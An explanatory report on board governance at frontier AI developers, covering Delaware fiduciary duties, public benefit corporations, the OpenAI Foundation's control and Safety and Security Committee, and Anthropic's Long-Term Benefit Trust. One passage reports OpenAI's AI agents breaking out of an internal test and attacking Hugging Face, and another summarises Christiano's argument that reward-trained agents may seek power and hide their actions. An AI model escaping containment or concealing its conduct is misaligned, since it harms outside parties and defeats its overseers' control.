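# Governance boards and public-interest directors at frontier AI developers

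## What does a board do, and what is a public-interest director?

A board of directors is legally responsible for a corporation. It appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it makes the decisions that are too large to leave to managers. In most companies, the shareholders choose the directors, who work for the shareholders' financial benefit. Two frontier AI developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day) are set up differently. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of the operating company. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board. The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, trace both designs to the worry that a developer that looks only to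 profit will make unsafe choices when they are profitable.

A public-interest director is a board member chosen by, or assigned to represent, someone other than the investors, so that the board considers the public's interest when it votes. Ordinary corporate law governs what these directors can do. For American AI companies, this is mostly the law of Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated.

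### From shareholders to chief executive

Shareholders elect the directors, but the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* gives the power to run the business to the board, which acts by majority vote. In *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc.*, a case about who counts as a director, the federal appeals judge Hardiman (2019) listed what boards do: they select senior officers, control their pay, delegate authority to them, make high-level policy, decide on financing, and supervise the enterprise as a whole. The list does not include training a model or reading its test results. The officers whom the board selects hire people to do that work.

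Control runs down this chain through the power to dismiss. Holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director at any time, for any reason or none, and the directors can do the same to the chief executive. (Where directors serve staggered terms, shareholders usually need a cause.)

A board can delegate a subject to a committee of one or more directors. The committee can use nearly all the board's powers over that subject, but it cannot change the company's bylaws or approve a merger. Only directors can sit on such a committee, so a safety council of outside experts does not have these legal powers.

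An ordinary share joins a vote to a claim on profits. A company's charter, its founding legal document, can pull the two apart. It can create a special class of shares whose holders elect some of the directors, and can even give those directors more than one vote each. Only the holders of that class may then remove those directors without cause. Founders use the device to keep control of a company after selling most of it. It also works for people who want no money at all: Anthropic's Class T shares let the trustees elect directors, while Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe the financial claim attached to them as very small. (All three were the company's outside counsel on the design.)

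### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors have legal duties of care and loyalty, called fiduciary duties. *The Delaware Way*, Delaware's guide for lay readers, explains both. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding and to read management's papers critically. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. It also forbids breaking the law for profit and requires a good-faith effort to see that the company complies with the regulations that apply to it.

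Courts enforce the duty of care lightly. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that directors with no conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, even if it turned out badly. A plaintiff who alleges carelessness must usually show gross negligence, and even then the company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages.

An independent director has no job at the company and no material business tie to it. Stock exchanges and courts value independence because it protects shareholders from managers who serve themselves. An independent director of an ordinary corporation owes shareholders the same duties as the chief executive does, and independence adds no duty to the public.

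Under Delaware law, an ordinary board may consider employees, customers or the public "only instrumentally", as a means to benefit stockholders. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, challenged part of this doctrine. He argued that most investors own shares in many companies, so a company that profits by damaging the wider economy may leave its own shareholders worse off. In the opinion published by the Delaware Courts, Vice Chancellor Laster remarked that McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", meaning costs that fall on people outside a transaction. *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024) reported that Laster rejected the claim in April 2024 because directors owe their duties with respect to the one firm they serve.

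People ask about AI boards in particular mainly because of externalities, the harms that fall on people outside the company. If a model helps somebody build a weapon, most of the victims will have no shares in the developer, no contract with it, and no vote on the model's release. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that regulators may know far less about the technology than the companies do, which makes it tempting to put the safeguard inside the company. Developers also face commercial pressure to release models quickly. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel in 2024, told TIME that time on the market with the best model brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing brings more confidence that a launch is safe.

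### The public benefit corporation

Since 2013 Delaware has offered a form of company that loosens the tie to stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a specific public benefit. Anthropic's is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, the directors "shall" run the company in a way that balances three things:

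- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the public benefit named in the charter.

The provisions around this mandatory wording take away most of its force. A PBC director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, so the people the form is meant to help have no claim in court on that basis. Only stockholders with a large enough holding may sue over how directors strike the balance. Directors also have a safe harbour, because the law treats the duty as met if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its stockholders and against objectives and standards that the board sets. It does not have to publish the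 report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

Israel summarised the form as giving a board "a flexibility, not a mandate", which seems right. Directors may favour the public at the stockholders' expense, but if they choose not to, they do not have to answer to the public.

A Delaware court first ruled on these duties in July 2026, when Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed a suit against directors of MPower, a PBC that lends to international students (*Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.*, 2026). MPower had run short of cash. Two funds that already held about 25% of its stock offered a rescue loan, on condition that they could convert nearly $109 million of older debt into shares at $2.25 each. The last financing round, in 2021, had valued each share at $15.50. The conversion would raise the funds' stake to about 85%. According to the complaint, holders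 of more than half the stock objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a vote.

When an ordinary Delaware company sells control, its directors must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after the 1986 case that set it. Cook held that this duty cannot bind PBC directors, because the statute tells them to balance price against other things. On that reading, the board of an AI developer that is a PBC could reject the highest bidder because it thought that bidder would be careless with the technology, which an ordinary board that had decided to sell could not do.

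The same ruling shows how little the balancing duty demands. Cook required facts suggesting that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests, but the plaintiffs had challenged only the search for a better deal, which concerns the stockholders' financial interests. Their reply that nothing in the record showed any balancing failed because they had not made that argument in their complaint and had never asked to inspect the company's books. The law firm Cooley concludes in *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) that the defence won because nobody had properly pleaded a failure to balance, not because the record "affirmatively demonstrated" that the directors had balanced the interests. This is one trial-court decision, and a plaintiff with board minutes might do better.

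McDonnell and Rozenshtein go further and argue that a benefit corporation can use the public interest as a mere pretext, with little in the legal form to prevent it. They are right that the form does little to compel directors to serve the public, but it does permit them to, which helps a director who already wants to say no.

### One vote under two kinds of company

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. Releasing it today instead of after three more months of testing would earn an extra $3 billion. The safety team estimates a 1% chance that an early release would cause a catastrophe, and expects the extra testing to remove that risk. The catastrophe would do $500 billion of damage, but the company could lose only what it is worth, say $50 billion. Other people would bear the remaining $450 billion.

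Stockholders gain $3 billion from releasing early, against an expected cost of 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, for a net gain of $2.5 billion. The expected cost to outsiders is 1% of $450 billion, or $4.5 billion. Leaving aside what users gain from having the model sooner, the early release makes the world $2 billion worse off.

The directors of an ordinary corporation should vote to release. They may count the $4.5 billion only to the extent that it might hurt the company through lawsuits, lost customers or harsher regulation. In practice the business judgment rule gives them room to delay, because a board can nearly always say that caution protects the firm's reputation and long-run value. But if a board recorded in its minutes that delay would hurt stockholders on balance, and chose delay anyway for the sake of strangers, stockholders could use those minutes as evidence in a lawsuit.

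In a PBC, the law protects directors who write exactly that, and it equally protects directors who vote to release, provided that they have informed themselves about all three interests and have no conflict of interest.

If management tells the board that the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected cost falls to $0.05 billion for the company and $0.45 billion for everyone else, and release looks right under either kind of charter. A mistake in the risk estimate can therefore matter more than the difference between the two legal forms. Few directors could check the estimate themselves. Delaware law protects a director who relies in good faith on what the company's officers report. A careful director should still question the report, but doing so takes technical knowledge or an adviser who has it.

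### Four questions about a seat on the board

Since a PBC board may lawfully decide either way, the result depends on who sits on it. Four questions describe a director's position: who appoints the director, to whom the director owes a duty, what information and votes the director has, and who can remove the director. The table answers these questions for five kinds of seat, as they usually work at a Delaware company.

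| Kind of seat | Who appoints | To whom the duty runs | Information and votes | Who can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government appointee | A minister or regulator | The corporation and its stockholders, unless a statute provides otherwise | Board papers and a vote | The government, if law or charter gives it that power |
| Stakeholder representative | Employees, customers or an outside organisation | The corporation and its stockholders | Board papers and a vote | The group that elects, if the charter is written that way |
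| Director chosen by a mission body | A trust or foundation with a stated purpose | The corporation and its stockholders, with balancing if it is a PBC | Board papers and a vote | The mission body |
| Ordinary independent director | Shareholders, usually from the board's own list | The corporation and its stockholders | Board papers and a vote | Shareholders |
| Non-voting observer | Whoever bargained for the seat | No director's duty; contract terms only | Usually board papers and discussion, no vote | Whoever holds the contractual right |

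In this report, public-interest directors include government appointees, stakeholder representatives and directors chosen by a mission body, but not ordinary independent directors. Observers are also excluded because they are not directors.

The column on duties hardly varies because a director's duties come with the office, regardless of who appoints the director. Israel notes that the directors elected by Anthropic's trust still owe fiduciary duties to the stockholders. A public-interest director of an ordinary corporation would therefore have a legal duty to put stockholders first, even if the appointing body wanted otherwise. The PBC form removes that obstacle, and the appointing body's power to appoint and remove directors gives them a reason to use their freedom, but each device is weak without the other.

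A government appointee has the best claim to speak for the public, because the public elects the government. McDonnell and Rozenshtein would give regulators one or a few seats on an AI company's board, but never a majority, partly for the information those seats would provide. They also warn that governments that want military AI may not be cautious themselves.

Stakeholder representatives already sit on the boards of cooperatives and credit unions, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein imagine AI safety organisations filling some seats at developers. Employees are a less obvious choice, because their interests may be close to investors' when profit conflicts with safety. TIME reported that OpenAI's staff held valuable equity when they joined the campaign to reinstate the chief executive, Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed in November 2023. The Corporate Governance Institute's *Boards of AI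 companies* reports that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, has called for members of the public on these boards. Someone would still have to select them, and which of the rows above they belonged to would depend on who did.

When a mission body chooses a company's directors, it also matters who chooses the body's own trustees or foundation board. These members often choose their own successors. That keeps investors out of the selection, but it also means that no outsider can correct the body if it drifts from its purpose.

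A board observer receives the board's information but does not have a director's responsibility. Wolf (2019), in *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers*, notes that observers typically attend meetings, receive the papers and join the discussion. In the *Obasi* case, the company had warned investors that its two observers might "significantly influence" the board's decisions. The court still held that they did not do a director's job, because they had none of a director's formal powers. Microsoft held a non-voting observer seat at OpenAI after Altman's return and later gave it up.

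## How does the OpenAI Foundation control OpenAI?

The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints every director of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can dismiss any of them. But nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they mostly supervise themselves. The effectiveness of the Foundation's control therefore depends on the detailed terms that two state attorneys general negotiated in 2025, and on a committee that can stop a model's release.

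### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit cannot sell shares, and training large models is expensive, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The subsidiary capped what investors could earn, and the nonprofit's board governed it. This board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

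OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the plan changed after the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, intervened. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control and to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. It completed this recapitalisation in October 2025, replacing investors' old interests with ordinary shares that have no profit cap.

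The Foundation received 26% of the company in the deal, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays off if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. At the end of 2025, the Foundation's shares were worth $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

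The Foundation's stake has probably fallen below 26%. Eadicicco and Duffy (2026), in *OpenAI files for IPO*, reported that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 and reached a valuation of $852 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, and the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake fell to about 22%, worth some $190 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, gives a similar figure of "close to $200 billion".

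The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from Class N shares, which only it owns, so a smaller stake in the company does not weaken its control of the board. The stake does affect its incentives. In the earlier example, releasing a model early earned stockholders an extra $3 billion, of which a 22% holder would get about $660 million. So the Foundation can stop a release, but it also stands to make a lot of money if the release goes ahead. OpenAI presents this financial interest as a merit because it ties the Foundation's resources to the company's growth.

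### What the Class N shares give the Foundation

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors. It also gives the board the power to remove them, but neither the memorandum nor Delaware's list of conditions describes that power as "sole." This leaves room for others, such as the other stockholders, to remove directors too, though the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

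The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its mission or its corporate governance guidelines;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares;
- create or issue other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

These powers last only as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, and under the memorandum the Foundation's board decides whether to give those shares up. The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or a material cut in Class N rights, but the memorandum does not require the attorney general's consent.

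### Safety decisions and the mission

OpenAI Group's charter allows its directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues, whereas an ordinary PBC board can lawfully put stockholders' money ahead of the public benefit. The clause expressly rules out "the pecuniary interests of stockholders" and every other interest. The Delaware Department of Justice lists this condition in the same words. The California Attorney General's memorandum ties the clause to Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a charter depart from the usual rule on how a board manages a company.

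In the example, the directors of an ordinary PBC may weigh the extra $3 billion against a 1% chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. An OpenAI Group director has to ignore the $3 billion and weigh the expected harm of $5 billion, which three months of testing would remove, against whatever good the model would do for humanity in those three months.

The clause puts the mission first, and the mission is wider than safety. A director who believes that a release would do a lot of good, for example because a delay would hand the lead to a more careless rival, could vote for it and still be faithful to the mission. But in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that the company must publish, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain found the promise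 still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, but little indication of how the company now regards it.

The memorandum also does not define "safety and security issues". The term presumably excludes subscription prices, but a military contract or a cut in the computing power available for safety tests is harder to classify. Classifying such a decision as commercial would allow stockholders' interests to be considered again. Not For Private Gain calls for OpenAI to publish the contract language on this point and to disclose whether the Foundation's safety committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

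### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, and OpenAI has committed to keeping it there. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment" across all of OpenAI. The California Attorney General's memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

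The committee's strongest power under the memorandum is to order safeguards. It can even stop a model's release when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's own rules would allow it. This is valuable because OpenAI writes those rules and could otherwise get around the committee by loosening them.

The committee's chair must be a Foundation director without a seat on the company's board. He may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets on safety. But this clause does not entitle him to hear about problems that managers have not reported to the board.

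In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because this happened during testing, the power to halt releases could not have prevented it. The committee would have had to know what was going on and use its wider authority over how OpenAI develops models. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents.

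Overseeing the company takes staff, and the committee's members are part-time. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help oversee the company, although it had hired people to run its grants. Under the memorandum, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its employees, models and research free of charge, and if the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee does lack help, the board could have demanded it from the company.

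### How a model reaches release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is the company's main safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides on release. Together with the attorneys general's conditions, it produces the following sequence:

1. OpenAI tests the model for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. If the model reaches the "High" threshold, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI needs such safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release.
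2. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders from across the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation.
3. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or somebody he designates, approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The SSC oversees the decision. It can demand further safeguards or stop the release.

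Until the SSC acts, everyone involved works for the company. The framework gives the committee only "oversight" of leadership's decisions, which is weaker than the memorandum's approval right. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it mentions neither the two separate entities nor the committee's power to halt a release.

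Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay" and had at other times held up a model by asking for more data before its "final review". So the committee examines at least some models before release. Kolter spoke of requesting delays, although the committee can order them, and he said nobody had pushed back.

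The framework may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version. The company had planned to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, but it classed its Astra model as Critical for cyberattacks before publishing the new safeguards.

In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with Californian and European AI law, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaches the new framework. But Not For Private Gain found that the new framework mostly covers models released outside the company, and lacks the *Preparedness Framework*'s rule that the Safety Advisory Group judges thresholds and safeguards. The advisory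 group's role therefore rests largely on company policy, which OpenAI can rewrite. The SSC's role is more secure, since the Foundation must notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority.

### Who sits on the two boards

The table combines OpenAI's list from June 2026 with the appointments that followed in July and September.

| Director | Foundation board | Company board |
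|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor | Chair | Chair |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Director | Director |
| Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman | Directors | Directors |
| David Vélez, Robin Vince (from July 2026) | Directors | Directors |
| Zico Kolter, chair of the SSC | Director | Non-voting observer |
| Paul Christiano, member of the SSC (from September 2026) | Director | Non-voting observer |

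OpenAI set up the SSC in May 2024 with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as members, so Altman, the chief executive, helped oversee his own decisions (OpenAI, 2024). Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Altman left the committee in September 2024, when Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The memorandum requires only the chair to stay off the company's board. Kolter and Christiano are the only Foundation directors without a company seat, so any committee member other than these two must sit on both boards. If those members are still D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, they hold three of the five votes.

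Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, studying how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. When he joined the Foundation's board, he publicly estimated the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He calls these numbers subjective beliefs and does not claim to have derived them from a precise model.

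He argues that companies may soon automate AI research, perhaps within months and perhaps only after several years, and that progress could then accelerate very quickly. Meanwhile, they train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide what they are doing. He thinks superintelligent AI built without better alignment would permanently escape human control, and that most people could die. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and he wants the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

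Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in that job he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He can still vote on OpenAI's models in the SSC. The Foundation chose him, so he is not a government appointee.

The Delaware Department of Justice's condition gave the Foundation one year from the restructuring to have "at least two directors", including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. With Christiano's arrival, the Foundation has two such directors, Kolter and Christiano. The California Attorney General's memorandum has a slightly different rule, under which "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the chair must serve only on the Foundation's board.

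Christiano, a new recruit, qualifies if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means in office when the parties signed in October 2025. Under the second reading, an existing director had to give up a company seat. OpenAI seems to have expected this, because it announced that a second Foundation director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. Moving an existing director would have reduced the overlap between the boards from nine people to eight, while adding Christiano left it at nine.

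### Can directors who sit on both boards control the company?

Critics doubted the Foundation's control from the start. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) described unanswered questions about the Foundation's independence, and OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked for details of the safeguards. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

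The voting numbers support the critics. If all eleven Foundation directors vote, dismissing a company director takes six votes, and only two of the eleven are not on the company's board. At least four votes would have to come from members of the company's board, possibly including the director facing dismissal. All nine company directors, including Altman, count as public-interest directors because a mission body appointed them, but the label means little when that body consists mostly of the same people.

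OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance" and to make the mission and commercial success advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings will know far more about it than a separate board of outsiders would. A board that learns of trouble late can do little about it.

Foundation directors owe their duties to the Foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, while company directors normally have to weigh stockholders' interests as well. On safety, however, the charter excludes stockholders' interests from consideration, so someone who sits on both boards has the same duty on each. A conflict remains wherever the Foundation and the company have to bargain, for example over the staff that the company must lend or over a sale of the business. The memorandum requires annual training to remind directors who sit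 on both boards that they serve the mission, and the company's own compliance chief helps give it.

Directors can have business ties to OpenAI despite their legal duty. Vélez and Vince both run companies that buy from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain argues that most of the directors have ties to OpenAI's business that could affect their judgement when the mission and money conflict. The memorandum requires a majority of the company's board to be independent, but the board itself decides who is independent.

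Weissman's charge was too strong even when he made it, because the nonprofit's board had dismissed Altman two years earlier. The delays Kolter described weaken it further, but Taylor's testimony at the same trial gives it some support. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, Taylor answered that the company "ensures safety" and that the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". His answer is limited evidence because the question was about research, but "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a body that can veto a release.

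The separate seats achieve little by themselves, because two people cannot win a vote of eleven on their own. The SSC is a better check on the company because it is small, its chair has no seat on the company's board, and it can halt a release without going through that board. But the full Foundation board normally decides who sits on its committees, and the memorandum restricts only the choice of chair, so directors who sided with the company against the SSC could change its members. The arrangement should work when the SSC is worried about a particular model and the other directors are willing to defer to it.

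### What a stock-market listing could change

Eadicicco and Duffy reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. The filing's governance terms are not public. According to ynet's *סם אלטמן*, Altman has since ruled out a listing in 2026, citing the work still to do on safety.

Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, investors who bought shares in a public listing of OpenAI could not appoint directors while the Foundation keeps its Class N shares. OpenAI would therefore probably become a controlled company, which is a listed company in which one holder elects most of the board. Stock exchanges exempt controlled companies from some governance rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The exemption would make less difference at OpenAI because the memorandum separately requires an independent majority, as well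 as audit, pay and nominating committees made up only of independent directors.

Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the contractual rights of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would both remain in force if the company went public. The SSC's approval right looks more vulnerable than the Class N powers because it rests on a contract between the Foundation and the company, and nine people serve on both boards.

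## How much control does Anthropic's trust have over its board?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, enough to dismiss the chief executive. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are separate from the directors they choose. Outside investors cannot outvote the trust, even though Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. The seven co-founders hold most of the votes on matters outside the trust's powers, and together with the employees they can probably overrule the trust.

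### A trust that serves a purpose

Most trusts hold property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so its trustees pursue a stated aim instead. That aim is the same three-way balance that Anthropic's directors must strike because the company is a public benefit corporation.

The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue, so someone else must be able to enforce the trustees' duties. Morley and colleagues write that the trust agreement gives this right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised the concern that investors could use this right to control the trustees. The post's author later heard from an independent person that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the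 trustees break the trust's rules, but had not verified this. Even if that is right, the company and its stockholders are not obviously suited to protect the public's interest.

In 2021, Anthropic wrote a precursor to the trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its first large funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company spent the time in between looking for weaknesses in the design and for people to serve. The trust replaced the committee that year.

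Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing:

- Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as chair;
- Kanika Bahl, head of the development charity Evidence Action;
- Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute;
- Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US;
- Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who now sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

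Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique first published on the blog AI Lab Watch in 2024. Robinson has also left. Shah still chaired the trust in October 2026, and Anthropic has announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, has joined.

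Trustees serve one-year terms, and the sitting trustees elect their successors. Before voting, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to re-evaluate each other often. Short terms also make it easy for a majority to drop a colleague who causes trouble, which could discourage dissent.

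The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

The trust started with the right to elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as Anthropic raised more money, with a majority guaranteed within four years. Anthropic said it phased in the trust's control so that it could correct an experimental structure. It also thought that a company works best with few people to satisfy while it is young, and needs more checks as it matures and affects more outsiders. In the same deal, investors from the 2023 funding round onward received a board seat of their own.

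The board has since grown to seven seats, four of which belong to the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, names the directors as of 7 October 2026, shortly before the listing. Common stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and of General Motors. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) reported Liddell's arrival in February. Anthropic did not announce who had appointed him, and loops concluded by elimination that the trust had.

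The trust's fourth seat was empty because the trustees had not replaced Jay Kreps, who had resigned five months earlier, in May. So although the trust had the right to choose a majority of the board, it had chosen only three of the six directors in office.

### Who votes on what

Anthropic set out its new share structure in October 2026, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. It has five classes of common stock, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them:

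| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes the Class T directors, a majority of the board | None |
| F | Founder LLC, a company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of all votes on general matters | None |
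| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share structure to those used by Zuckerberg, Musk, and the New York Times. Unusually, Anthropic's founders share control with a trust that has no money in the company.

General matters include the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each co-founder still at the company has one vote on how Founder LLC casts its 50.1%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If a simple majority decides, four co-founders can settle any ordinary stockholder vote, including the election for the seat that preferred stockholders used to fill. Outside investors therefore seem to have lost the only director they could choose themselves.

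The founders' votes do not depend on how much stock they own. Their Class A holdings, including some options, come to about 1.7 billion shares, or roughly an eighth of the company. At the offer price of $83, that is about $20 billion each. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that they sold 23.65 million shares in the offering. They could sell far more without reducing their share of the Class F vote.

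According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board splits into three groups of similar size when most of the co-founders have gone and the Class F share ends. The groups serve staggered three-year terms. This slows a hostile takeover, because somebody who bought up the Class A shares would need more than one annual election to replace all the directors whom stockholders can vote on.

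Staggered terms could also weaken the trust. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors from a staggered board only for cause unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and disagreeing with the trustees about safety would be unlikely to count as cause. The trust's control after the founders leave will therefore depend on whether Anthropic's charter lets the trust remove its four directors without cause.

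Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules and does not have to have an independent nominating and governance committee. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. OpenAI could not do the same under its agreement with California. The exemption matters less for the four trust seats, since the trustees have the final say on who fills them.

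### Could the trust dismiss the chief executive?

The trust has no direct power over the chief executive's job, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It has to act through the directors. Take the earlier example of a model that would earn an extra $3 billion if the company skipped three months of safety testing. Suppose that Amodei insists on the early release, the trustees lose confidence in him, and the other three directors support him. The result then depends on the four Class T seats:

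| Class T seats | Votes to dismiss | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four directors agree with the trustees | 4 | 3 | The chief executive loses his job |
| One of the four sides with management | 3 | 4 | He stays, unless the trust replaces that director and the board votes again |
| One seat is empty | 3 | 3 | He stays, unless the trust fills the seat and the board votes again |

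The trustees cannot tell the directors how to vote, because each director must reach an independent judgement. But the trustees can choose people who share their concerns and remove those who disappoint them. If a full trust of five decides by simple majority, three trustees could indirectly replace the chief executive of a company worth about $1.1 trillion.

Each director has one vote, so the founders' 50.1% would not help Amodei in a board vote. But it would keep him on the board, since the trust cannot remove a director it did not elect. If he were dismissed as chief executive, he could remain one of the seven directors supervising his successor.

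A motion needs a majority to pass, so a tied vote changes nothing. The trustees can end a deadlock by filling their own vacancy, and loops urged them to "get on" with it. They had been slow before, and *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained about an earlier seat that the trust had left unfilled.

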